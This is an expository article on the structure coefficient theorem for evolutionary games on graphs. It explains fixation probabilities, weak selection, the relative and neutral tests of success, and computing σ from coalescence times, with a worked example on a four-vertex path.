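# The structure coefficient theorem for evolutionary games on graphs, and its limits when payoffs are not additive

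## What is an evolutionary game on a graph, and what does it mean for a strategy to succeed?

An evolutionary game on a graph is a mathematical model of natural selection in a population with a fixed structure. The graph consists of points (vertices) and lines (edges) that join some pairs of points. One individual lives on each vertex, and individuals joined by an edge are neighbours. Neighbours play a game against each other, and their payoffs raise or lower the rate at which they reproduce. Offspring inherit their parent's strategy and take over neighbouring vertices. Biologists apply such models to bacteria, animal groups and the cells of a tissue. The same equations describe social learning if "reproduction" means that one person copies another's behaviour.

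Population structure matters because it determines who interacts with whom. In a well-mixed population, where any two individuals are equally likely to interact, cooperators who give up some of their own payoff to help others lose ground to defectors who accept help and give none. On a graph, offspring settle next to their parents, so cooperators tend to have cooperators as neighbours and some of their help goes to other cooperators. *Games on graphs* (Allen and Nowak, 2014) traces the study of this effect to Nowak and May, who put the Prisoner's Dilemma on lattices in 1992 and found that cooperators could persist there. *Evolutionary dynamics on graphs* (Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak, 2005) replaced the lattice with an arbitrary graph and founded evolutionary graph theory.

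A year later, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues found in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* that selection favours cooperation when the benefit of a cooperative act divided by its cost exceeds the number of neighbours, k. They derived the rule for graphs on which everyone has the same number of neighbours and the population is much larger than that number. Simulations on less regular networks roughly agreed with the rule when k was the average number of neighbours. The rule arises because, when a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty vertex, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other neighbours, so it receives one extra benefit but bears a cost for each of its k neighbours.

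That rule covers a game with a single benefit and a single cost. Most two-strategy games have four payoffs that cannot be reduced to a benefit-to-cost ratio, and for these games "selection favours" needs a careful definition.

### Payoffs and reproductive rates

Call the two strategies A and B. Four numbers describe the game:

| | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|
| A earns | a | b |
| B earns | c | d |

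Each individual plays against every neighbour and keeps the average of the payoffs. Write f for this average. An A player with one A neighbour and two B neighbours has f = (a + 2b)/3. If some edges are stronger than others, the average gives them more weight. In the version of the model that Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, use, an individual with average payoff f reproduces at rate

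F = 1 + δf.

The 1 is a baseline that everyone shares, and δ is the strength of selection, or how much the game affects reproduction.

Ohtsuki and colleagues sum payoffs instead of averaging them. When everyone has k neighbours, this multiplies every f by k, which has the same effect as increasing δ. On a graph where some individuals have many more neighbours than others, summing, unlike averaging, gives the well-connected individuals higher payoffs.

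### One step of the process

Completing the model requires a rule for who replaces whom. The smallest connected graph whose vertices are not all alike is a line of three vertices. If an A occupies the left end and Bs occupy the other two vertices, the A meets only a B and averages b. The B in the centre has one neighbour of each type and averages (c + d)/2. The B on the right averages d.

Under death-birth updating, a random individual dies, each with probability 1/3 here, and its neighbours compete for the vacancy in proportion to their reproductive rates. If the left end dies, its only neighbour is the B in the centre, whose offspring moves in, and A is extinct. If the right end dies, another B takes its place and nothing changes. If the centre dies, the two ends compete, and A wins with probability

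(1 + δb) / (2 + δb + δd).

When δ = 0, this probability is 1/2, so in one step A spreads with probability 1/6 and vanishes with probability 1/3. Payoffs affect only the contest between the two ends, which are two steps apart.

Under birth-death updating, an individual first reproduces, with probability proportional to its rate, and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. The three rates on the line add up to S = 3 + δ(b + c/2 + 3d/2). With probability (1 + δb)/S the A on the left reproduces, and its offspring can only land in the centre, so A spreads. With probability (1 + δ(c + d)/2)/S the centre reproduces, and half the time its offspring lands on the left end and replaces the A, which eliminates the strategy. If the right end reproduces, a B replaces a B and nothing changes. At δ = 0, A spreads with probability 1/3 and vanishes with probability 1/6, whereas under death-birth updating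 these two probabilities are swapped.

The order of birth and death also affects whether selection favours cooperation. Under birth-death updating, a cooperator at the edge of a cluster competes directly with a neighbouring defector who benefits from its help. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that selection then never favours cooperation on the regular graphs they studied, whatever the ratio of benefit to cost. Under death-birth updating, individuals one place back from the boundary also compete, and selection can favour cooperation. Allen and Nowak list four further rules, including imitation updating, in which an individual may also keep its own strategy.

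### Fixation and neutral drift

Without mutation, one strategy eventually occupies every vertex, after which nothing can change. Biologists call this fixation. The fixation probability ρ_A is the chance that A takes over the population when it starts at a single, uniformly random vertex and every other vertex is B. ρ_B is defined the same way for a single B in a population of A. Because the two probabilities describe different starting populations, they need not add up to 1.

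The natural baseline is neutral drift, the case δ = 0, in which payoffs have no effect and A and B are only labels. Probabilists call this process the voter model. A neutral mutant placed at a uniformly random vertex of a connected graph with N vertices fixes with probability 1/N under either update rule. Eventually, everyone alive descends from just one of the N individuals present at the start. Allen, Sample and colleagues (2015) use this fact in *The Molecular Clock of Neutral Evolution Can Be Accelerated or Slowed* to show that the neutral fixation probabilities of the N vertices sum to 1. A randomly placed mutant's fixation probability is the average of these, which is 1/N.

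The neutral fixation probability can differ between starting vertices. On the three-vertex line, let x be this probability for a single A on the left end. Under death-birth updating, this A is twice as likely to vanish as to spread, so it reaches the centre with probability 1/3. A single B then remains on the right end, and by symmetry it takes over with probability x. This gives x = (1 − x)/3, so x = 1/4 for each end. The probabilities for the three vertices average 1/3 under either updating rule, so the centre has 1/2. Under birth-death updating, the A on the left end is twice as likely to spread as to vanish, so x = 2(1 − x)/3, which gives 2/5 for each end and 1/5 for the centre.

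Maciejewski (2013), in *Reproductive Value in Graph-structured Populations*, proved that on graphs with unweighted edges, a vertex's neutral fixation probability is proportional to its number of neighbours under death-birth updating, because a well-connected individual has more chances to fill a neighbour's vacancy. Under birth-death updating, it is proportional to the reciprocal of that number, because a well-connected individual can be replaced by the offspring of more neighbours. The baseline fixation probability is therefore 1/N when a mutant is equally likely to appear at any vertex, but it can differ when mutants appear more often at some vertices than at others.

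### Why theorists assume weak selection

Once δ is above zero, the future of the population depends on the whole arrangement of A and B. A graph with N vertices has 2^N arrangements, or about 10^30 for N = 100. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that no general formula or efficient algorithm can determine which strategy succeeds at arbitrary selection strength unless P = NP, meaning that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Whether P = NP is still unknown. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, report that exact analysis at general selection strengths remains feasible only on special structures such as stars, where one hub connects to every other vertex.

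Weak selection is the way around the obstacle. Theorists let δ shrink towards zero and keep only the first-order effect:

ρ_A = 1/N + δ × (a number set by the payoffs, the graph and the update rule) + terms of order δ².

The number in brackets is the slope of ρ_A at δ = 0. Calculating it requires only the statistics of neutral drift, which are far easier to obtain than those of the full process. Ohtsuki and colleagues also give a biological reason for assuming weak selection: many factors contribute to an organism's reproductive success, and the game is just one of them. This is plausible for many traits, but less so for a behaviour that survival depends on. In that case, the sign of the slope at δ = 0 does not guarantee what happens at larger δ.

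### Two tests of success

There are two common ways to define success. A passes the relative test if ρ_A exceeds ρ_B or, in terms of slopes, if A's slope is larger than B's. It passes the neutral test if ρ_A exceeds 1/N or, in terms of slopes, if A's slope is positive.

Suppose N = 100, so that a neutral mutant fixes with probability 0.01. If ρ_A = 0.009 and ρ_B = 0.008, A passes the relative test but fails the neutral one, because selection opposes a lone A but opposes a lone B more strongly. If instead ρ_A = 0.011 and ρ_B = 0.012, A passes the neutral test but fails the relative one, because selection favors a lone A but favors a lone B more strongly. The definitions allow both cases because ρ_A describes rare A players surrounded by B, while ρ_B describes the reverse.

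Each test fits a different biological question. When mutations are very rare and equally likely in both directions, the population is nearly always all A or all B. It switches from all B to all A at a rate proportional to ρ_A, and back at a rate proportional to ρ_B, so in the long run it spends ρ_A/ρ_B times as long in the all-A state as in the all-B state. The relative test therefore identifies the strategy that is more common over a long history. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) compares strategies in this sense. The neutral test applies to a single appearance of a new type, and shows whether selection makes its takeover more likely than chance alone would.

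Writers use the word "favour" in two senses. For Allen and colleagues, selection favours A over B if ρ_A > ρ_B. Wang and colleagues say that evolution favours cooperation if a cooperator's fixation probability exceeds 1/N, and favours defection if that probability is below 1/N. The claim about defection holds for the game behind the benefit-to-cost rule, but not in general, because a lone defector among cooperators may also have a fixation probability below 1/N.

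### Three games and the interaction term

Whether the tests can come apart depends on a simple property of the payoffs. Consider a player who switches from B to A. Against an A partner the switch changes the player's payoff by a − c, and against a B partner by b − d. A game has equal gains from switching if these two changes are the same, which is the condition a + d = b + c. The interaction term measures the departure from it:

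Δ = (a − c) − (b − d) = a − b − c + d.

Three games will serve as examples. In the first two, A is cooperation, B is defection, and the benefit β and cost γ satisfy β > γ > 0.

The 2006 rule is based on the donation game, in which a cooperator loses γ so that the partner gains β, and a defector does nothing. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. If either cooperates by shovelling, both get home and gain β. A lone shoveller loses γ, while two shovellers lose γ/2 each. A player's better reply in this game is to do the opposite of what the other player does.

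In a coordination game, each strategy is the better reply to itself, so a > c and d > b. The payoffs below are for two hunters who each choose between stag (A) and hare (B). Catching a stag takes both hunters and is worth 4 to each. A hare hunter gets 3 if the partner hunts stag and 2 if both hunt hare. Both do best if both hunt stag, but hare is the safer choice against a partner equally likely to choose either, with an average payoff of 2.5 compared with 2 for stag. Nowak and colleagues call stag Pareto efficient and hare risk dominant.

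| Game | a | b | c | d | Gain against A (a − c) | Gain against B (b − d) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation | β − γ | −γ | β | 0 | −γ | −γ | 0 |
| Snowdrift | β − γ/2 | β − γ | β | 0 | −γ/2 | β − γ | γ/2 − β |
| Coordination (stag and hare) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 3 |

In the donation game, Δ is zero because switching to cooperation lowers a player's payoff by γ whatever the partner does. Δ is always negative in the snowdrift game, because β exceeds γ, and always positive in a coordination game, because a − c is positive and b − d is negative.

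The name "interaction term" comes from another way of writing the payoffs. Let s equal 1 for a focal player who uses A and 0 for one who uses B, and let t do the same for the partner. The focal player's payoff is then

d + (b − d)s + (c − d)t + Δst.

When Δ = 0, the last term disappears and the payoff is additive, meaning that it is the sum of one part that depends on the player's own strategy and another that depends on the partner's. Allen and colleagues note that the relative test and the neutral test always agree for additive games under weak selection. In the snowdrift and coordination games, the product st remains, and the two tests can give different answers.

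## What does the structure coefficient theorem say, and why is it true?

For the relative test, a single inequality decides every two-strategy game, including the snowdrift and coordination games, whose payoffs are not additive. Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, proved that weak selection favours A over B exactly when

σa + b > c + σd.

The number σ depends on the population's size and structure, the update rule and the mutation rate, but it is the same for every game. Nowak and colleagues named it the structure coefficient a year later. Anyone who knows σ for a structure can work out which strategy selection favors in any game on it by putting the four payoffs into the inequality.

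### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns a process with mutation. When an individual reproduces, its offspring inherits the parent's strategy with probability 1 − u, and with probability u it takes A or B at random. Mutation keeps bringing both strategies back, so the population never permanently becomes all A or all B. In the long run it spends a fixed fraction of its time in each possible state, and these fractions form the stationary distribution. Selection is said to favour A over B if the average frequency of A over this distribution, written ⟨x⟩, is greater than 1/2.

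The theorem also covers populations that are not arranged on a graph. The population must have a finite number of states, and each state must record everything that affects payoffs, which means each player's strategy and "location" (a vertex, an island, a group membership). Payoffs must be linear in a, b, c and d with no constant term, as they are when players add up or average what they earn from their partners.

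Three further assumptions concern the update rule:

1. The probabilities of moving between states are differentiable in δ at δ = 0. Death-birth and birth-death updating both qualify. A rule under which everyone copies the best-paid neighbour does not, because even the smallest payoff difference then decides the outcome.
2. The rule treats the two strategies alike. Swapping the names A and B, and swapping the payoffs to match, gives the same process with the names swapped.
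3. Selection does not disfavour A in the game with b = 1 and all other payoffs 0. Only A players ever earn anything in this game, so the requirement is mild.

### Why the condition is linear

Let p_S be the stationary probability of state S, and x_S the frequency of A in that state. Then ⟨x⟩ is the sum of x_S p_S over all states. Since x_S depends only on S, the game can change ⟨x⟩ only by changing the probabilities p_S.

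Payoffs affect reproduction only after multiplication by δ. The transition probabilities are therefore functions of the four products δa, δb, δc and δd. The stationary probabilities solve a finite system of linear equations built from these transition probabilities, and Tarnita and colleagues solve it by ordinary elimination. Adding, multiplying and dividing the equations never separates a δ from its payoff, so near δ = 0 each solution has the form

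p_S = (m₀ + m₁δ + …) / (n₀ + n₁δ + …),

where m₀ and n₀ contain no payoffs, while m₁ and n₁ are weighted sums of a, b, c and d. After any common factors cancel, n₀ cannot be zero, because p_S is a probability and cannot grow without limit. The slope of p_S at δ = 0 is (m₁n₀ − m₀n₁)/n₀², which is again a weighted sum of the four payoffs. Adding up these slopes, each multiplied by x_S, gives

⟨x⟩ = 1/2 + δ(k₁a + k₂b − k₃c − k₄d) + terms of order δ².

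The 1/2 appears because A and B differ only in name when δ = 0. So for small δ, selection favours A when k₁a + k₂b > k₃c + k₄d. The four weights depend on the population and its update rule but not on the game. If the two sides are equal, the first-order effect vanishes and the theorem does not determine which strategy selection favours.

A large well-mixed population provides an explicit case. Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008), in *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, derived a formula for any number of strategies. With two strategies it reduces to

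⟨x⟩ = 1/2 + δ × N(1 − u) / (8(1 + Nu)) × (a + b − c − d).

All four weights are equal here, so σ = 1. More frequent mutation moves ⟨x⟩ closer to 1/2 but does not change which strategy is more common on average.

### Why one number is enough

In general there are still four weights, and symmetry reduces them to two. Swap the names of the strategies. B now plays the part that A played before: it earns d against its own type and c against the other. The same formula therefore gives the average frequency of B:

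1/2 + δ(k₁d + k₂c − k₃b − k₄a) + terms of order δ².

Every individual is either A or B, so the two average frequencies add up to 1 and their first-order terms must cancel:

(k₁ − k₄)(a + d) + (k₂ − k₃)(b + c) = 0.

This holds for every choice of payoffs only if k₁ = k₄ and k₂ = k₃. Tarnita and colleagues reach the same result from the inequalities alone. Since A and B cannot each be favoured over the other, the condition for A and the condition for B with its inequality reversed must hold for the same games. The weights in one are then a positive multiple λ of the weights in the other. This gives k₄ = λk₁ and k₁ = λk₄, so λ = 1.

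The argument depends on B losing whatever average frequency A gains. The relabelling step fails for the neutral test because ρ_A and ρ_B can both exceed 1/N.

Write k for the shared value of k₁ and k₄, and k′ for that of k₂ and k₃. Then

⟨x⟩ = 1/2 + δ[k(a − d) + k′(b − c)] + terms of order δ²,

and dividing the bracket by k′ gives the theorem with σ = k/k′. The game with b = 1 matters at this point. Its first-order effect is δk′, so the assumption about it ensures that k′ is not negative. If k′ were negative, dividing by it would reverse the inequality, and A would win when σa + b < c + σd.

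If k′ = 0 and k is positive, σ is infinite and the condition becomes a > d, so only payoffs between players of the same type matter. If k = 0 and k′ is positive, σ is zero and the condition becomes b > c, so only payoffs between players of different types matter. In principle, σ can also be negative, in which case raising a, which only A players earn, would make A rarer.

Tarnita and colleagues checked the result by simulation. They fixed a = 1 and d = 0 and varied b and c. The theorem then predicts that the straight line c = b + σ separates the games that favour A from those that favour B. They simulated a cycle, a star, a regular graph and a random graph, with two million runs for each pair of payoffs, and found boundaries of this form under both death-birth and birth-death updating.

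The proof shows that σ exists but gives no general method for calculating it. McAvoy and Wakeley (2020), in *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory*, provided one by expressing the weights on a − d and b − c in terms of properties of neutral drift. Their formula also gives the size of the shift in ⟨x⟩, whereas σ gives only its direction.

### Favoured compared with what?

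The theorem compares average frequencies, while the relative test compares fixation probabilities. The two comparisons agree when mutation is very rare and equally likely in both directions. The population then spends ρ_A/ρ_B times as long in the all-A state as in the all-B state, so the fraction of time it spends as all A is

p = ρ_A / (ρ_A + ρ_B).

The frequency of A is 1 in the all-A state and 0 in the all-B state, so ⟨x⟩ = p. It exceeds 1/2 exactly when ρ_A > ρ_B. *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure* (2018) contains a full proof of this limit and adds correction factors for when mutation is biased or when all-A and all-B populations replace their members at different rates.

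In the previous section's population of 100, if ρ_A = 0.009 and ρ_B = 0.008, the average frequency of A is 9/17, or about 53%. Selection therefore favours A by the theorem's standard, although A fails the neutral test. If instead ρ_A = 0.011 and ρ_B = 0.012, the average frequency of A is 11/23, or about 48%, so selection favours B, although A passes the neutral test.

"Better than neutral" can therefore mean two things. The theorem compares A with its neutral abundance, 1/2. The neutral test compares ρ_A with the neutral fixation probability, 1/N. Writing s_A and s_B for the slopes of the two fixation probabilities at δ = 0 and substituting them into the formula for p gives

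⟨x⟩ = 1/2 + δN(s_A − s_B)/4 + terms of order δ².

The average frequency gives only the difference between the slopes, but the neutral test requires the sign of s_A itself. Allen and colleagues caution, when they use the theorem, that the inequality does not in general determine how either fixation probability compares with 1/N. In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014) call a type "favoured" if it passes the relative test and "beneficial" if its fixation probability exceeds the neutral baseline. They point out that both types can be beneficial at once, or neither.

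Antal and colleagues proposed average frequency as the more general measure because it makes sense at any mutation rate. When mutations are frequent, a new mutant often appears before the previous one has taken over or died out, so fixation probabilities no longer describe what the population does.

### What the value of σ means for a game

The coefficient multiplies a and d, the payoffs that players earn against their own type. When σ = 1, all four payoffs count equally and A wins if a + b > c + d. In a coordination game, this is the condition for A to be risk dominant. In the snowdrift game, it means that selection favours shovelling when β exceeds 3γ/2.

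When σ is greater than 1, encounters within a type count for more. If a > d, the inequality becomes

σ > (c − b) / (a − d).

For the stag and hare payoffs (4, 0, 3 and 2), the right-hand side is 1.5. Selection favours hare, the safer choice, when σ is below 1.5, and stag, the more rewarding one, when σ is above it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, where c > a > d > b, the right-hand side is always greater than 1, and σ must exceed it for selection to favour cooperation.

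When σ is less than 1, selection can favour spite, in which an individual pays a cost to harm another. Suppose that a spiteful A pays γ to take η away from its partner, while B does nothing. Then a = −γ − η, b = −γ, c = −η and d = 0, and for σ between 0 and 1 the theorem favours spite when

η/γ > (1 + σ) / (1 − σ).

Spite has a small opening even in a well-mixed population, because nobody plays against themselves. An A player in a population with j A players has j − 1 partners of its own type, whereas a B player has j partners of type A. *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* (2008) uses an imitation process in which ρ_A exceeds ρ_B exactly when A's payoff advantage over B, added up over j = 1 to N − 1, is positive. Carrying out the sum gives

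(N − 2)a + Nb > Nc + (N − 2)d,

so σ = (N − 2)/N. Tarnita and colleagues report the same value for death-birth and birth-death updating in a well-mixed population at any mutation rate. With this σ, spite wins only if η is more than N − 1 times γ. Paying the cost sets the actor back against all N − 1 rivals, while the harm sets back only one of them. In a population of 100, the harm would have to be more than 99 times the cost.

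### The link with the critical benefit-to-cost ratio

With the payoffs of the donation game, the theorem's condition for cooperation is σ(β − γ) − γ > β, or β(σ − 1) > γ(σ + 1). If σ > 1, selection favours cooperation when β/γ exceeds the critical ratio

r = (σ + 1) / (σ − 1),

and solving for σ gives

σ = (r + 1) / (r − 1).

Either r or σ can therefore be calculated from the other. For example, if the benefit-to-cost ratio must exceed the number of neighbours k, then σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1). As σ falls towards 1, r grows without limit, and at σ = 1 no ratio is high enough to favour cooperation. When σ is between 0 and 1, r is negative and corresponds to the threshold for spite.

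Because σ is the same for every game, a theorist can calculate it from whichever game is simplest. Tarnita and colleagues point out that using the donation game often avoids calculating the probability that three individuals share a strategy, which the general game can require.

An additive game can decide the outcome of games that are not additive because synergy between players does not affect which strategy is more abundant under weak selection. Tarnita and colleagues made this point in reply to Wild and Traulsen, who had argued in 2007 that the general payoff matrix captures synergy, which the donation game leaves out. The inequality depends on the payoffs only through a − d and b − c, whereas the interaction term is Δ = (a + d) − (b + c). Raising a and d by the same amount therefore changes Δ but not the inequality.

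For the relative test, any game can therefore be replaced by a donation game with the same a − d and b − c. Its benefit and cost are

β′ = [(a − b) + (c − d)]/2 and γ′ = [(c − a) + (d − b)]/2.

Here β′ is what a player gains when its partner switches from B to A, averaged over the player's own two strategies, and γ′ is what a player loses by switching from B to A, averaged over the partner's two strategies. The stag and hare game gives β′ = 2.5 and γ′ = 0.5. Among structures with σ > 1, selection therefore favours stag over hare exactly where it would favour a donation in which the donor loses 1 and the recipient gains 5. A hunter who switches to stag gains 1 against a stag hunter and loses 2 against a hare hunter, but these two effects enter the relative test only through their average, a loss of 0.5.

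### Structures other than graphs

Clustering of strategies does not require a fixed network. Tarnita and colleagues report σ for a model in which each player has a visible trait, described by a whole number, and plays only with others who have the same number. An offspring inherits its parent's number, except that it moves one step up or down with probability v each. Players compete for reproduction with the whole population. For a large population with rare strategy mutation,

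σ = (1 + 4ν)/(2 + 4ν) × [1 + √((3 + 12ν)/(3 + 4ν))],

where ν is v multiplied by the population size (or by twice the population size if everyone reproduces at once). When ν is close to zero, nearly everyone shares a trait and σ is close to 1. As ν grows, σ rises towards 1 + √3, or about 2.73, which corresponds to a critical benefit-to-cost ratio of about 2.15. Frequent trait changes help cooperators because players who still share a trait are then likely to be close relatives, and so to share a strategy.

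In another model, each player belongs to K out of M sets, such as clubs or workplaces, and plays once with another player for every set they share. Players imitate both the strategies and the memberships of successful players, and occasionally pick new sets at random. As the rate of switching sets increases, σ rises and then falls. With ten sets, one membership each and rare strategy mutation, the formula gives a σ of about 1.12 when the scaled switching rate is 0.1, about 2.8 when it is 3, and about 1.17 when it is 100. σ is low when players rarely switch because they all end up in the same set, and low when they switch constantly because no set keeps its members long enough for a cluster of cooperators to form.

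In *Calculating Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, Nathanson, Tarnita and Nowak (2009) showed that σ in models like these measures how much more often a player meets its own type than the other type, on a suitably weighted average over neutral drift. Their formula requires every player to compete with every other to reproduce, so it does not cover games on graphs. They also note that local competition can make σ negative.

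σ combines the effect of clustering with the effect of local competition, meaning whom a successful individual displaces, so it cannot be a simple measure of who meets whom on a graph. On a graph where everyone has the same number of neighbours, death-birth and birth-death updating are identical under neutral drift, since each replaces a random individual with the offspring of a random neighbour. Strategies therefore cluster to the same degree under both rules, yet on a large graph of this kind σ is above 1 under death-birth updating and close to 1 under birth-death updating.

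### Updating without imitation

In all of these models, strategies spread by reproduction or copying. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2021) instead studies individuals who ignore what others earn. Each has an aspiration level, which is the payoff it hopes to reach. At every step, a random individual compares its payoff with its aspiration level, and the further it falls short, the more likely it is to switch to the other strategy. It can switch even if none of its neighbours uses that strategy, so neither strategy can take over permanently, and only the average-frequency meaning of "favoured" applies.

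Zhou and colleagues proved that σ = 1 under aspiration updating for every weighted graph on which nobody plays against themselves. This holds even if individuals have different aspirations and respond differently to a shortfall. Even without selection, copying often leaves neighbours with the same strategy because they inherited it from the same source. Under aspiration updating without selection (δ = 0), each individual switches independently of everyone else, so a neighbour is equally likely to be A or B whatever the individual itself plays. The expected payoff is therefore (a + b)/2 for an A player and (c + d)/2 for a B player, and the strategy with the higher expected payoff becomes more common.

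In simulations with 1,000 individuals and payoffs b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1, the average frequency of A passed 1/2 at the predicted value, a = 6. This happened on random, regular and scale-free networks (in which a few individuals have very many neighbours), each with three distributions of edge weights.

The result changes if aspirations depend on the strategy in use. When A players aspire to α_A and B players to α_B, selection favours A if

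a + b > c + d − 2(α_B − α_A).

The network still makes no difference, but the condition now has a constant term that no value of σ can produce. Giving A and B different aspirations breaks the assumption that they differ only in their payoffs, so the relabelling argument no longer applies. In the donation game the condition becomes α_B − α_A > γ, so cooperation is favoured if defectors' aspiration exceeds cooperators' by more than the cost of cooperating.

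## How is the structure coefficient computed for a given graph?

Under aspiration updating, σ is 1 on every graph, but under death-birth updating it depends on the graph, and the 2009 theorem doesn't show how to calculate it. For several years theorists had exact values only for special structures, mostly graphs where everyone has the same number of neighbours. Allen and colleagues then found a method that works on any connected graph, weighted or unweighted. Its hardest step is solving a system of linear equations.

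The method computes the structure coefficient σ from the donation game, so it only has to consider pairs of individuals. It finds the game's critical benefit-to-cost ratio r and converts it into σ = (r + 1)/(r − 1).

### An average that neutral drift does not change

The method uses random walks. A walker at vertex i steps to neighbour j with probability p_ij, the weight of the edge between them divided by the total weight of i's edges. On an unweighted graph, every neighbour is equally likely. Let π_i be the total weight of i's edges divided by the sum of these totals over all vertices. On an unweighted graph, this is i's degree (its number of neighbours) divided by the sum of all degrees. Then π_i p_ij = π_j p_ji, because both sides equal the weight of the edge between i and j divided by that sum over all vertices.

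Let s_i be 1 if vertex i holds an A and 0 if it holds a B. The degree-weighted frequency of A is the sum of π_i s_i over all vertices. Under neutral death-birth updating, this frequency does not change on average in any step. If j dies, the expected new value of s_j is the average of s over j's neighbours, so the expected change in the frequency is π_j(Σ_i p_ji s_i − s_j). These changes sum to zero over all j because Σ_j π_j p_ji = π_i.

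On the three-vertex line from the first section, the weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A single A on the left end vanishes with probability 1/3, which lowers the weighted frequency by 1/4, and spreads to the centre with probability 1/6, which raises it by 1/2. The expected change is therefore zero. Since the weighted frequency ends at either 0 or 1, the neutral fixation probability must equal its starting value of 1/4, as found in the first section.

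### What selection adds

With selection, the neighbours of a dead individual no longer have equal chances. To first order in δ, neighbour i fills the vacancy at j with probability

p_ji × [1 + δ(f_i − the average payoff of j's neighbours)].

An individual therefore gains when it earns more than the others competing for the same vacancies, and these competitors sit at the ends of two-step walks from it. Write f_i⁽²⁾ for the expected payoff at the end of a two-step walk from i. The expected change in the weighted frequency in one step is

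(δ/N) Σ_i π_i s_i (f_i − f_i⁽²⁾).

In the donation game, a player's payoff is −γ if it cooperates, plus β times the share of cooperators among its neighbours. Let M_n be the probability that both ends of an n-step walk hold cooperators, where the walk starts at vertex i with probability π_i. The expected change becomes

(δ/N) × [−γ(M₀ − M₂) + β(M₁ − M₃)].

M₀ and M₁ describe the cooperator, which always loses γ and receives β from cooperating neighbours. M₂ and M₃ describe its competitor two steps away. The competitor loses γ if it also cooperates, and it receives β from its own cooperating neighbours, which are three steps from the original cooperator.

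The first-order effect of selection on the fixation probability is the sum of these changes from the appearance of the mutant until one strategy takes over. Because the bracket is already multiplied by δ, the values of M_n can be calculated under neutral drift.

### Tracing ancestors backwards

Under neutral drift, it is easier to follow individuals' ancestors than their descendants. Traced back in time, an individual's lineage stays at its vertex until the birth that filled it, then jumps to the parent's vertex, which is a random neighbour. Two lineages are thus random walkers that merge when they meet.

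The coalescence time τ_ij is the expected number of jumps, counting those of both walkers, before walkers from i and j meet. It is zero if i = j. Otherwise

τ_ij = 1 + ½ Σ_k (p_ik τ_kj + p_jk τ_ik).

The 1 counts the next jump, which each walker is equally likely to make. The system has one equation for each pair of vertices, and it has exactly one solution if the graph is connected.

Coalescence times determine how long two individuals share a strategy. The process starts with one A mutant at a random vertex and Bs everywhere else. Two individuals can both be A later only if their lineages, traced back to the start, have merged and their common ancestor was the mutant. The common ancestor is the mutant with probability 1/N. A random death affects one of the two lineages with probability 2/N, so one of them jumps every N/2 steps on average. If a pair's coalescence time is one jump longer,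 the pair therefore spends N/2 × 1/N = 1/2 step less as two As on average.

Now let t_n be the mean coalescence time between the two ends of an n-step walk:

t_n = Σ_ij π_i p_ij⁽ⁿ⁾ τ_ij,

where p_ij⁽ⁿ⁾ is the probability that n steps lead from i to j, and t₀ = 0. Summed over the whole process, M₀ − M₂ comes to t₂/2 and M₁ − M₃ comes to (t₃ − t₁)/2. The fixation probability of cooperation is therefore

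ρ = 1/N + (δ/2N) × [−γt₂ + β(t₃ − t₁)] + terms of order δ².

If t₃ is greater than t₁, selection favours cooperation when β/γ exceeds

r = t₂ / (t₃ − t₁),

and converting r gives

σ = (−t₁ + t₂ + t₃) / (t₁ + t₂ − t₃).

If t₃ is less than t₁, r is negative, and selection can favour spite but not cooperation.

### A worked example: the path of four

Number the vertices of a four-vertex line 1 to 4. The end vertices have one neighbour each and the inner vertices have two, so the weights π are 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6. By symmetry τ₃₄ = τ₁₂ and τ₂₄ = τ₁₃, which leaves four unknowns:

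- τ₁₂ = 1 + τ₁₃/4
- τ₂₃ = 1 + τ₁₃/2
- τ₁₄ = 1 + τ₁₃
- τ₁₃ = 1 + τ₂₃/2 + (τ₁₂ + τ₁₄)/4

In the first equation, for example, if the walker at 1 jumps, it meets the other walker, because its only neighbour is 2. If the walker at 2 jumps instead, it is equally likely to land on 1 or 3, so the pair (1, 3) arises with probability 1/4.

Substituting the first three equations into the fourth gives τ₁₃ = 2 + 9τ₁₃/16, so τ₁₃ = 32/7. The other values are then τ₁₂ = 15/7, τ₂₃ = 23/7 and τ₁₄ = 39/7.

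We then average these times over walks of each length. For each pair of vertices, the table gives the probability that a walk starts at either one and ends at the other.

| Ends of the walk | Coalescence time | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same vertex | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 | 15/7 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 and 3 | 23/7 | 1/3 | 0 | 5/12 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 4 | 32/7 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
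| 1 and 4 | 39/7 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |

Multiplying each column by the coalescence times gives t₁ = 53/21, t₂ = 32/21 and t₃ = 61/21. The critical ratio is 32/(61 − 53) = 4, and

σ = (−53 + 32 + 61)/(53 + 32 − 61) = 40/24 = 5/3.

Individuals on this path have 1.5 neighbours on average, but selection favours donating only if the benefit is more than four times the cost. The same threshold applies on a very large graph where everyone has four neighbours. The path's σ is just above 1.5, the value above which selection favours stag over hare.

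### Regular graphs

On a regular graph, where everyone has k neighbours, the t_n follow without solving for any individual τ_ij. Start two walkers at the same vertex i and let τ_i⁺ be the expected number of jumps before they meet again. Allen and colleagues prove two identities:

t_(n+1) = t_n − 1 + Σ_i π_i p_ii⁽ⁿ⁾ τ_i⁺ and Σ_i π_i² τ_i⁺ = 1.

The first holds because lengthening a walk by one step is like letting one walker jump, which brings the two walkers one jump closer to meeting unless they were already together. If nobody is their own neighbour, a one-step walk never returns to its start, so t₂ = t₁ − 1. This equation holds for the path of four.

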